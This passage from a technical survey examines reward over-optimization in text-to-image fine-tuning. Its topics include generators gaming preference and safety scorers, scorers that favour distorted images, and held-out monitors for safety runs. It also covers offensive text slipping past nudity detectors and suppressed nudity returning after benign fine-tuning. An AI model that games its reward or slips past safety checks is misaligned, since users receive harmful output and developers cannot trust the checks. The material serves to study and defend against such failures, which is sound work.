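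They optimized the random noise from which each image starts, without changing the generators' weights. At each step, the program used the reward model's gradient to adjust the noise so that the image would score higher. They then ran a separate classifier for sexual content on the images from before and after optimization, and calculated how much of each person's visible area was bare skin.

PickScore raised the share of images that the classifier labelled sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The prompts had the form "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone", with no mention of nudity or sexual content. This resembles gaming because the score rose while an outside measure of harm got worse, but PickScore was never meant to measure safety.

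The sexual-content classifier may itself be biased against women. That bias is less likely to explain the whole difference, though, because the skin measurement counts pixels and doesn't depend on the classifier.

The same process changed the apparent race and gender of people in the images. With HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of the images of Black people were classified as showing White people after optimization. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the images labelled female were labelled male afterwards. When Abdel Magid and colleagues compared scores for sets of images that differed mainly in race or gender, HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest.

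A scorer's average on a fixed set of images doesn't predict very well how much optimizing for that scorer will shift the demographics of generated images. *MJ-Bench* (2024) measured how evenly scorers treat demographic groups, with higher numbers meaning more equal scores. HPS got 87.8 and ImageReward 85.0, ahead of PickScore at 81.2 and CLIP at 75.2, yet HPS and ImageReward caused the strongest shift towards White faces. This is probably because optimization amplifies even a small preference over many steps.

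Attractiveness seems to matter as well as race and gender. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found signs that models trained on human preferences favour attractive faces, with ImageReward less affected than the others. This bias matters for safety training when the reward includes a preference or aesthetic score, as Han and Lee's did.

Safety classifiers could cause a similar shift through their false alarms. For example, a nudity classifier might wrongly flag 3% of harmless images of men and 10% of harmless images of women. If a generator draws men and women equally often, the classifier would flag 6.5% of its harmless images. If fine-tuning reduced the share of women to 20%, that figure would fall to 4.4%, even though the generator produced no fewer harmful images. The correction formula would treat this as a fall in harm because it assumes one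 fixed specificity. Calculating the flagged rate separately for images of men and women, and counting the images in each group, would reveal the change.

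## Janus-Pro under four rewards: comparing training scores with outside scores step by step

UnsafeBench measured judges' errors on a fixed set of images, but a generator's images keep changing during fine-tuning. Comparing scores only at the end of training also can't show when the training score and the outside scores began to diverge. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tracked both kinds of score over about 3,000 training steps. The rewards rose while some outside scores fell, and most of the scorers tested were bad at detecting the distorted objects that appeared under every reward.

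The generator was Janus-Pro, which produces an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text, rather than by diffusion. The rewards measured how attractive an image was and how well it matched its prompt, not whether it was safe.

### What carries over to a safety reward

Reinforcement learning works the same way whatever the scorer measures and however the generator produces images, so the generator loses no reward for a flaw that the scorer does not detect, whether that is a sixth finger or a nude in an unusual style. Kumar and colleagues also used one of the rewards, HPS, as the preference model for SafeDiffusion-R1, so its behaviour under training is directly relevant here.

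The step counts don't carry over to safety rewards, since they depend on the generator, the reward and the learning rate. A falling outside score also means something different when both judges measure safety. A generator rewarded for clearly recognisable objects may draw less beautiful pictures without gaming the reward, because beauty and recognisability are different goals. But if two safety judges use the same definition of harm, and one's harm rate falls while the other's rises, at least one of them is making more mistakes than before.

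False alarms also put a floor under an outside judge's harm rate, whereas a preference score can keep improving for a long time.

### Which scores rose and which fell

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro under four reward settings. The first used HPS. The second used Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. The third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

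Of the eight scores tracked during training, four (HPS, Aesthetic Score, PickScore and DeQA) measure quality or human preference, three (Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore) measure the match with the prompt, and UnifiedReward measures both. A score is outside evidence only for a run that didn't train on it, so HPS can serve as outside evidence for the Grounding DINO run but not for the run trained on HPS.

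| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | What the images looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Grounding DINO, ORM | Vivid, oversaturated, objects less faithful to the prompt |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | Preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | ORM | Preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
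| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both rewards, more moderately | No clear fall reported | Still oversaturated and unrealistic |

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The plots for the HPS run stop at 1,200 steps because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

Scores of the same type tended to rise together. In a repeat with the seven-billion-parameter model, training on Grounding DINO also raised ORM, since both respond to recognisable objects. A researcher who trained on one and checked only with the other would have seen what looked like independent confirmation. Testing a nudity reward with another nudity detector carries a similar risk.

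Some of the outside evidence is positive. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate images generated from WISE, a public set of prompts that require some world knowledge. For the small model, realism rose under all four rewards, for example from 0.355 to 0.452 under HPS. For the larger model, it fell from 0.547 to 0.475 under HPS and to 0.517 under Grounding DINO, but rose under the other two. The small model's original images may have been poor enough for almost any reward to improve them. GPT-4o may also have missed some of the distortions. A run can improve on one outside measure and get worse on another, so whether it looks like gaming depends partly on which measures are chosen.

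Combining HPS with Grounding DINO helped because each reward penalizes flaws that the other misses. Grounding DINO gives low scores to oversaturated pictures in which the requested objects disappear, and HPS gives low scores to dull pictures. But neither reliably penalizes structural artifacts such as a bent tennis racket, a duplicated limb or a human body with a bear's head, and all four settings produced artifacts of this kind. A second reward can only help with flaws that it detects, so adding a second nudity classifier to a safety reward would not reduce violence.

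### Scorers that preferred the distorted image

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to test the scorers on these artifacts. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had identified artifacts in only one. A good scorer should give the clean image the higher score. Accuracy in the table counts a tie as half right, and the last column leaves ties out.

| Scorer | Preferred the clean image | Tied | Preferred the distorted image | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
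|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% | 40% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% | 74% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% | 78% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% | 78% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% | 81% |

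Random guessing on 202 pairs would usually be right between 43% and 57% of the time. HPS and DeQA were no better than guessing. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score did worse, which suggests that they give somewhat higher scores to features that accompany the artifacts. ORM and Grounding DINO were right about three-quarters of the time when their scores for the two images differed, but in most pairs they gave both images the same score.

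If artifacts spread during training, a scorer that mostly gives images with and without artifacts the same score would produce a flat curve, and one that favours artifacts could produce a rising curve. A researcher might read the flat curve as stability and the rising one as progress. Adding more scorers of these types wouldn't help much, because they also fail to penalise artifacts.

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, the best scorer in the table. Its score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. A program repeatedly rewrote the question, keeping the versions that best separated about 200 labelled examples. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 202 test pairs were separate from those examples, so the 80% figure may be too high.

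The ArtifactReward score, plotted alongside the training curves, did not rise meaningfully under any of the four reward settings. This shows that the other rewards didn't remove artifacts, but not that artifacts became more common.

The pair test would be easy to adapt for safety. Before training, a researcher could collect pairs of images from the same prompt in which only one image is harmful, including styles and kinds of harm that the training classifier handles badly. A judge that, on most of these pairs, scores both images the same or scores the harmful image as safer shouldn't be the only outside judge.

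### The same divergence in diffusion models

Janus-Pro's different design doesn't seem to explain the pattern, which also appears in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained that model to render text correctly. Over 600 steps, the text score rose from 0.58 to 0.93, while HPSv3, a newer preference score, fell from 9.70 to 8.11. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), the training reward also kept rising after the outside scores had peaked, and faces and objects became frontal and rigid.

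GARDO, He and colleagues' remedy, penalizes only the images whose reward looks untrustworthy. For each image, the program calculates

uncertainty = share of the batch it beats on the reward − average share it beats on two other scorers

An image that beats 95% of the batch on the reward but only 30% on the other scorers gets an uncertainty score of 0.65. The program then penalizes the generator for moving away from a reference version on roughly the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. The other scorers are Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, which the paper also lists among its "unseen" metrics. They supply no reward, but they influence which images the penalty affects, so they aren't held out.

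The distinction shows up in the results for GenEval, a reward that checks objects, counts and positions.

| Score | Role in GARDO | Untouched | Plain training | GARDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Reward | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Aesthetic Score | Steers the penalty | 5.07 | 4.80 | 5.09 |
| ImageReward | Steers the penalty | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | Unseen | 22.40 | 21.92 | 22.34 |
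| HPSv3 | Unseen | 9.70 | 6.73 | 9.27 |
| CLIP score | Unseen | 28.2 | 28.4 | 29.4 |

GARDO beat plain training on every outside score, so the method seems to work. Both scores that steer its penalty ended higher than the original model's, but two of the three scores it never used ended slightly lower. Someone who checked only the scores that steer the penalty would miss these declines.

He and colleagues also identify a problem that could be worse for safety rewards. GRPO divides each reward by the spread within its group, so when all the images score almost the same, tiny, meaningless differences become large updates. A safety classifier that passes nearly every image creates this situation. Training may then keep pushing the generator towards the classifier's quirks after useful learning has ended. Removing the division helped a little in the text-rendering experiment, where the HPSv3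 score ended at 8.32 instead of 8.11.

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They measure how far the reward drops when the image changes very slightly in the worst direction:

sharpness = average of [ reward of the image − lowest reward within a small distance ρ of it ]

A reward's sharpness is high when the reward depends on fragile details of the pixels. One study fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the reward and tracked sharpness during training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so these outside scores tended to be lower when the reward was sharper.

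Those correlations come from a training run, where two quantities can move in opposite directions without one causing the other. For a safety classifier, sharpness might reveal nudity that passes because of a faint texture. It probably wouldn't reveal a kind of harm the classifier never learned to recognise, since such an image can still pass after any small change.

### Where the over-optimization curves peak

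Research on language models has given a mathematical form to the idea that an outside score first rises and then falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) couldn't afford enough human ratings to trace the curve, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized a language model against one of these smaller models, and recorded the gold score during optimization.

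They measured the amount of optimization with the KL divergence, which describes how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original. Let d be its square root. The gold score R, counted from zero at the start, followed one of two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest, with no training involved. In both formulas, a reflects the early gain and b reflects how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. Setting each formula's slope to zero gives its peak.

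| Method | Peak at d = | Gold score at the peak | Back to the starting score at d = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | a / (2b) | a² / (4b) | a / b, or 2 times the peak |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(a/b − 1) | b × e^(a/b − 1) | e^(a/b), or about 2.7 times the peak |

For instance, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and is gone by d ≈ 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the curve up to n = 60,000, which is a fairly demanding test. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

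Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If an image generator behaved the same way, an outside score that peaked at step 1,000 would fall back to its starting value by about step 2,700. The analogy is rough because Gao and colleagues studied neither images nor safety classifiers.

KL is also a poor guide to when to stop. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for similar progress, and a small, targeted change can alter a model's behaviour a lot while barely affecting KL. In those experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

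*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data used to learn the reward. With M preference comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Increasing M from 10,000 to 100,000 raises log M only from 9.2 to 11.5, so ten times the data supports about 25% more KL and a gain about 12% larger.

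Some evidence suggests similarly slow growth for images. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained generators against reward models built from different numbers of human votes. The generator trained using 10,000 votes beat the original in 53.7% of comparisons, and the one trained using 5.6 million votes beat it in 64.2%. If safety classifiers behave the same way, collecting more labels will delay over-optimization but won't remove the need to watch for it.

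### Tracking a safety run

None of these formulas gives a developer the values of a and b in advance, so the practical answer is to measure. A tracking procedure for a safety reward could work like this:

1. Choose prompts that training won't use, covering more kinds of harm than the training classifier scores. Fix one random seed per prompt, so that every checkpoint starts from the same noise and differences between checkpoints come from the weights.
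2. Choose two outside judges. Use one as a monitor during training and don't run the other until the end. Estimate both judges' sensitivity and specificity on labelled images from the untouched generator.
3. Save checkpoints often. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes grid-like artifacts that faded in and out during training, which a comparison of only the first and last checkpoints could miss.
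4. At each checkpoint, count the images flagged by both the training classifier and the monitor, by only one of them, and by neither. Record FID and the CLIP score too, to catch broken images.
5. Put an interval on the held-out gap, the monitor's rate minus the training classifier's, and on any change in the monitor's rate.
6. Write down the stopping rule before training starts.

Both judges score the same images, so the interval should use their disagreements. If the monitor alone flags B of N images and the training classifier alone flags C, then

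gap = (B − C) / N

95% interval = gap ± 1.96 × √(B + C − (B − C)² / N) / N

The same formula works for a change in the monitor's rate between two checkpoints, where B is the number of prompts whose image became flagged and C is the number whose image stopped being flagged.

Suppose the rule is to stop when the monitor's rate is above its lowest earlier value at two checkpoints in a row, with the whole interval for the increase above zero both times. Here is an invented run with 2,000 prompts and one image per prompt. The last column corrects the monitor's rate for its errors, assuming 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

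| Step | Training classifier's rate | Monitor's rate | Gap | Monitor's rise since its lowest rate | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 12.0% | 4.0 ± 1.4 | – | 2.9% |
| 500 | 4.0% | 10.5% | 6.5 ± 1.3 | – | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 11.5% | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 2.1% |
| 1,500 | 1.0% | 14.0% | 13.0 ± 1.5 | 3.5 ± 1.6 | 5.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 16.5 ± 1.6 | 6.5 ± 1.8 | 10.0% |

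(The intervals assume that the two judges flag 100 images in common at the start and 8 at the end, and that between 10% and 17% of the images change verdict between the checkpoints compared.)

The training classifier's rate improves at every step, falling from 8% to 0.5%. The monitor's rate falls at first, then climbs to 17%. The rise at step 1,000 could be chance, but the rises at steps 1,500 and 2,000 are too large to be chance. The rule therefore stops the run at step 2,000, and the developer goes back to step 500.

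With images from 200 prompts instead of 2,000, the final rise would be 6.5 ± 5.6 points, the rise at step 1,500 would be indistinguishable from chance, and the rule wouldn't have stopped the run by step 2,000.

Requiring two checkpoints in a row delays the stop but keeps one odd reading from triggering it. The exact start of gaming is hard to locate anyway. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested automatic detectors on six language-model runs with a reference estimate of when the hacking began. General-purpose AI agents often detected the hacking but dated it too early or too late, and simpler monitors gave no alarm in three of the six runs. Giving the simpler monitors the training score didn't make them more accurate.

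### Why a widening gap can be innocent

If training eliminated all harmful images, a judge with 90% specificity would still flag about 10% of the images. If the training classifier flagged 0.5%, the gap would be 9.5 points, more than double the 4-point gap at the start of the invented run and the same as the gap at step 1,000.

The training classifier also has false alarms, but they don't keep its rate up in the same way, because training steers the generator away from harmless images that lose reward when flagged. This may have happened with Clark and colleagues' swimsuits. At the start of the invented run, the true harm rate was about 2.9%. Even if the training classifier caught 90% of that harm, real harm would account for only 2.6 of the 8 percentage points in its rate, and false alarms would account for the rest. Most of its improvement could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which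 would widen the gap without any gaming.

The rise in the monitor's own rate, from 12% to 17%, is stronger evidence because a fixed floor of false positives can't produce it, but the floor may not be fixed. If the true harm rate stayed at 2.9% and the monitor's specificity fell from 90% to 85%, its rate would reach 17%. A drop of that size is quite plausible when the images change. On UnsafeBench's hate-related images, Q16 had a specificity of only 83%.

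People could tell these explanations apart by checking a sample of the flagged images. The monitor flags 340 images at step 2,000. If harm has risen to 10%, about 160 of them are harmful, but if only the false alarms have increased, about 46 are. In a random sample of 50, people would find roughly 24 harmful images in the first case and 7 in the second.

A rising reward can also reflect a real improvement. In *Z-Reward* (2026), a generator's reward for quality and prompt match rose during training, and human raters confirmed the gains in blind comparisons with the original generator's images. A gap between training and outside scores is therefore a reason to inspect the images, but it doesn't prove that the generator is gaming its reward.

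### How a judge stops being held out

Once the monitor has found a problem, developers could add a check for it to the reward. Ban and colleagues did something similar for image quality. They examined 205 cases in which their fine-tuned FLUX.2 model did worse than the original, and found two recurring exploits of the preference reward. The model added unrequested garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. They then had a vision-language model check for both during a new training run.

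They tried two ways of using these checks. One gave images extra reward for passing, and the other used the checks only as a veto:

preference reward after the veto = the lower of zero and the original reward, if a check finds the exploit; otherwise the original reward

The veto gives no reward for avoiding an exploit. The vetoed model beat the original FLUX.2 in 63.5% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the version with the extra reward won only 52.6%. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the win rates were 56.7% and 47.3%. This fits Ban and colleagues' concern that a rewarded check becomes another target to exploit, though the extra term may also have diluted the other rewards. The veto didn't improve the overall result by itself, since the model trained without any checks won 64.2% with Gemini as judge.

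A judge used in training, even only as a veto, is no longer an independent measure of the results. Suppose two images contain garbled text and each has a preference reward of 1.2. The check detects the text in one image and cuts its reward to zero, but misses it in the other. If a clean image has a reward of 0.8, training favours the garbled image that the check missed. After thousands of updates, a low flag rate from this check could mean that garbled text is rare, or that the generator has moved towards garbled text that the check misses. A safety classifier used as a veto would have the same problem.

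Using a judge to choose a checkpoint also makes its scores less trustworthy, though the effect is milder. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true flag rate of 17%, and a researcher measures each on 2,000 independent images and picks the one with the lowest measured rate. On average, that rate will be about 15.4%. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts removes this bias, but a checkpoint that was chosen because it produces harm the judge misses will probably score well on new prompts too. The stopping rule in the invented run affects the monitor's scores in the same way, so the procedure keeps a second judge in reserve.

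Ban and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to pick the best of five checkpoints in each run and reported its win rates on the same 1,000 prompts, so Gemini wasn't a held-out judge. Other Gemini models also wrote the checklists behind part of the reward. GPT-5.4 wasn't used to pick checkpoints. For the final model, which averages the weights of a run with the veto and a run without it, the win rate was 66.0% with Gemini as judge and 57.2% with GPT-5.4. For a second version trained with PickScore, the rates were 62.6% with Gemini and 62.3% with GPT-5.4, so the selection doesn't seem to have inflated Gemini's figures consistently.

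In blind votes by Arena leaderboard users, the final model scored 69 points higher than the original FLUX.2. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 60% of direct comparisons, a rate between the two automatic estimates.

Using a good judge as a reward can still be worthwhile. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to the HPS reward, GPT-4o's realism score for the small Janus-Pro rose from 0.452 to 0.576. They could show this because GPT-4o was not part of the reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses a large vision-language model only for evaluation. A developer who moves a safety judge into training therefore needs another judge, with different blind spots, to check whether harm actually fell.

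## Harm the detectors do not look for: offensive words in pictures and content that returns later

A developer who tracks a generator with good outside judges can still miss harm in two ways. The judges may not be built to detect the harm, as when a nudity detector scores a picture with a slur written in it. Or the harm may be absent from the current model's images but return when somebody fine-tunes the model for another purpose. Both can give an unsafe generator a clean score, though neither is gaming in itself.

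### Offensive words in harmless pictures

Early versions of Stable Diffusion could barely spell, but newer generators write legible text on signs and T-shirts, including insults and slurs if the prompt contains them. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, AAAI 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called ToxicBench. It combines 218 prompt templates, such as a little panda holding a sign that says a given word, with 437 offensive words. The researchers kept 100 of the words for testing, which gives 21,800 test prompts.

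NudeNet's labels cover only body parts and faces, so it can't detect an offensive word in a picture of a panda with a sign. It should flag such pictures about equally often whether the word is a slur or "truck", so its flag rate doesn't measure this harm. A prompt-match score doesn't help detect it, just as it doesn't help detect nudity.

The table shows how often three detectors flagged images from the offensive prompts. MultiHeaded and Stable Diffusion's safety filter are visual classifiers that UnsafeBench also tested. The third detector, in the last column, extracts the words with text recognition and scores them with Detoxify, an open classifier for toxic text. The results for Infinity, which generates images without diffusion, come from the paper's extended version (2025).

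| Generator | MultiHeaded | Stable Diffusion's filter | Text recognition + Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16.24% | 46.45% | 90.83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 13.95% | 33.18% | 76.43% |
| Infinity | 9.67% | 31.23% | 64.78% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.40% | 34.32% | 60.64% |
| SDXL | 6.63% | 27.45% | 49.66% |

Reading the text works far better than looking at the scene. The filter probably does as well as it does because it uses CLIP, which can partly read words in images. But the table has no results for the same pictures with harmless words, so some of the filter's flags could be false alarms.

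The percentages aren't quite sensitivities, because an image is harmless if SDXL garbles the word until nobody can read it, and the detector should pass it. But the researchers chose the 437 words because Detoxify scored each above 0.9 for toxicity, so the pipeline would probably do worse on offensive words in general.

Its real misses have two main causes. A small spelling error can lower the toxicity score to below 0.1 even when a person still recognises the word. Some phrases are offensive only in context. For example, "yellow fever" on a hospital sign names a disease, but beside people of a particular ethnicity it can refer to a sexual preference.

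A vision-language judge could in principle handle both problems if its policy covers offensive language and its instructions include reading all the text in the image. Kumar and colleagues didn't include such a judge in this comparison. Their training data would be a good test for one because it contains pairs of images that are nearly identical except for one word.

### What happened when researchers tried to remove the words

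To measure whether a safety method works, the researchers compare the target word with the text in the image using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Extra text inflates this distance, so they use the smallest distance between the target and any short run of words in the image. For the target "truck" and a picture that reads "open truk sign", the ordinary distance is 11 and the adjusted one is 1.

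A good method should raise the adjusted distance a lot for offensive words and very little for harmless ones. Three existing methods did poorly: ESD, the concept-erasure method from the ShieldDiff comparison; AURA, which dampens neurons that respond to toxic text; and Safe-CLIP, which retrains the text encoder to move unsafe prompts towards safe ones.

| Method | Generator | Rise for harmless words | Rise for offensive words | Difference |
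|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.10 | 3.30 | 1.20 |
| AURA | Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.20 | 2.56 | 0.36 |
| Safe-CLIP | Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.65 | 2.87 | 0.22 |
| New fine-tuning | Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.07 | 3.63 | 1.56 |
| New fine-tuning | DeepFloyd IF | 3.78 | 4.72 | 0.94 |
| New fine-tuning | SDXL | 4.75 | 5.69 | 0.94 |

(Safe-CLIP's published before-and-after values don't match its stated rises, so that row may contain an error.)

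AURA and Safe-CLIP damaged harmless text in images almost as much as offensive text. ESD looks better, but it was applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which couldn't render text properly even without it.

The new method takes an image containing an offensive word and makes a near-copy with a harmless word in its place. It then trains the generator to produce the harmless copy when given a noisy version of the offensive image and the offensive prompt. Training changes only the few attention layers that draw text, such as layer 10 in Stable Diffusion 3. When the researchers instead fine-tuned all of that model's joint attention layers, the distance for offensive words rose by only 0.49.

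Seven people also judged images from before and after fine-tuning. The share they called unsafe fell from 78.67% to 26.56% for offensive words, and from 76.41% to 11.45% for misspelled ones. But the share of harmless words the judges could read also fell, from 83.43% to 55.40%.

Kumar and colleagues describe this as preserving harmless text, which seems generous because harmless text lost about a third of its readability. If offensive words lost the same proportion, that alone would have lowered their unsafe share from 78.67% to about 52%. Roughly half of the improvement may therefore come from the generator becoming worse at writing text in general.

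### Nudity that came back after training on Pokémon

The second case involves nudity, which NudeNet does cover. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) suppressed nudity in Stable Diffusion v1.4 using ESD and a similar method, SDD, which teaches the generator to treat a forbidden concept as if the prompt were empty. They then fine-tuned the model on harmless pictures, as an ordinary user might do to get a new style.

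The harmless pictures came from three anime-style collections: Pokémon (which has no people in it), Naruto, and 1,000 images from the illustration site Danbooru. The researchers checked all three for exposed body parts, though some Danbooru pictures were mildly suggestive. They fine-tuned for 5,000 steps, either changing all the main network's weights or training a LoRA, a small set of added weights.

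An image counted as nude if NudeNet's detector found any of five exposed body parts with a confidence above 0.5. The table gives the average rate of nude images over four sets of prompts, some explicit and some only suggestive.

| Safety method | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, all weights | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
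| ESD, LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| SDD, all weights | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |

The first row is the control. The same training slightly lowered the nudity rate of the model without a safety method, so the pictures don't seem to have taught the generator nudity. In the safety-tuned models, the suppressed content came back. After training on Danbooru, three of the four had closed about 70% of the gap between their original nudity rate and the control's final rate, and ESD with LoRA had closed 43%.

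False alarms are unlikely to explain this rise. Kim and colleagues warn that NudeNet sometimes mistakes balls or fruit for breasts, and a switch to anime could change its error rate. But after training on Danbooru, the fully fine-tuned ESD model had a flag rate of only 9% on clean prompts, while its rate on one set of explicit prompts rose from 24% to 71%.

Other harms also returned after fine-tuning. With prompts meant to produce harmful images, Q16, at a threshold of 0.5, flagged 41.4% of the ESD LoRA model's images before fine-tuning and 60% to 70% afterward.

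The likely reason is that suppression leaves the concept in the model. If W₀ is the original set of weights, the final model is

W₀ + safety update + fine-tuning update

The fine-tuning update seems to have partly learned the reverse of the safety update. In one experiment, the researchers trained an update on five photographs of sneakers with the safety update attached, then added the sneaker update alone to the original model. With an explicit prompt, 62% of the images were harmful, compared with 32% when they trained the sneaker update with the safety update detached. This result comes from only one prompt, but it fits the larger pattern.

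The proposed remedy, Modular LoRA, removes the safety update before fine-tuning and puts it back afterward. After fine-tuning on Danbooru, the nudity rate was 8.5% for ESD and 2.3% for SDD. The remedy works only if whoever fine-tunes the model cooperates, because anyone with the weights can leave the safety update off.

Later work found the same problem in other cases. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) erased ten celebrities from a generator. After only 20 steps of fine-tuning, a measure of how far they had returned reached 12%. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) fine-tuned a safety-edited version of FLUX. Of 43 images rated safe before the fine-tuning, 12 were no longer rated safe afterward, though not all 12 were necessarily unsafe.

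### Why today's images cannot reveal it

Even a perfect judge, or a person who looked at every image, would measure only the model's current harm rate. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and two models with similar rates beforehand can have very different rates afterward. SDD with LoRA looked slightly safer than ESD with LoRA before fine-tuning, at 3.7% against 4.5%, but was much worse after fine-tuning on Pokémon data, at 21.3% against 12.0%.

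Modular LoRA and ordinary LoRA fine-tuning start from the same safety-tuned model, so their images are the same at the start. For ESD on Danbooru, one method ends at 8.5% and the other at 25.3%.

More samples from the current model can reveal the noise-dependent nudity that Komaei Koma and colleagues studied, but not what later fine-tuning will bring back. Attacks on the current model may hint at what could return. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) searched supposedly cleaned models for hidden representations of harmful concepts, and one it found still made the original generator produce a harmful image. But developers can't tell from such a hint how often the concept will appear after fine-tuning.

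### Fine-tuning a copy and scoring it again

The direct test is to fine-tune a copy of the model on harmless data, then score it with the same prompts, judges and thresholds as before. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, turned this into a benchmark and found that many safety methods degrade substantially. If h is the harm rate in percent, they define

Δ = h after fine-tuning − h before

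robustness = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

They then combine robustness with safety, prompt match and image quality in a harmonic mean, so high scores on some can't offset a very low score on another. I find the raw harm rates easier to interpret. A model whose harm rate doesn't change gets a robustness of only 0.5, and the formula is very sensitive to units. A rise of five percentage points gives a robustness of 0.007 if Δ is entered as 5, but 0.49 if it is entered as 0.05.

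The results depend heavily on the fine-tuning data and method. When all the weights were tuned, SDD's rate was 14.8% after Pokémon and 37.8% after Danbooru, so a test with Pokémon alone would have missed the much higher rate. Alam and colleagues found that LoRA generally weakened already robust methods less than full fine-tuning did. In Kim and colleagues' results, LoRA gave lower rates than full fine-tuning for ESD but higher ones for SDD, so a developer should test both.

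In Kim and colleagues' experiments, nudity returned early in fine-tuning, before the model had properly learned the anime style. With small datasets, it then became less common as the model overfitted to the new pictures. A developer should therefore score the copy every few hundred steps, as when tracking a safety run. Fine-tuning the original generator in the same way provides a control, since a new dataset can by itself change the harm rate or the judge's accuracy.

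Some newer safety methods try to prevent removed content from returning. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) simulates later fine-tuning while removing a concept. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) restricts the directions in which its updates can move the weights. It reports that this takes about six minutes on consumer hardware, compared with two hours for Meta-Unlearning on a much larger machine. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures how quickly a model relearns removed content.

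Testing a model with the same kind of fine-tuning that its developer trained it to resist is circular, much like grading ShieldDiff with NudeNet. The test should use data and settings that the developer didn't simulate.

### Whether either case involves gaming

Detectors miss some kinds of harm even before any safety training. Gaming happens when training shifts a generator's images towards those kinds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images contain offensive words before training against a nudity classifier. If 50 still do afterwards, the classifier misses this harm, but training hasn't increased it. If the number rises to 200 while the nudity rate falls, training has probably shifted the harm from nudity to offensive words.

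ToxicBench doesn't show such movement, because its prompts ask for the offensive words and the generators write them without any training against a visual classifier. The new fine-tuning method copies target images and uses no safety reward, so it has no score to game.

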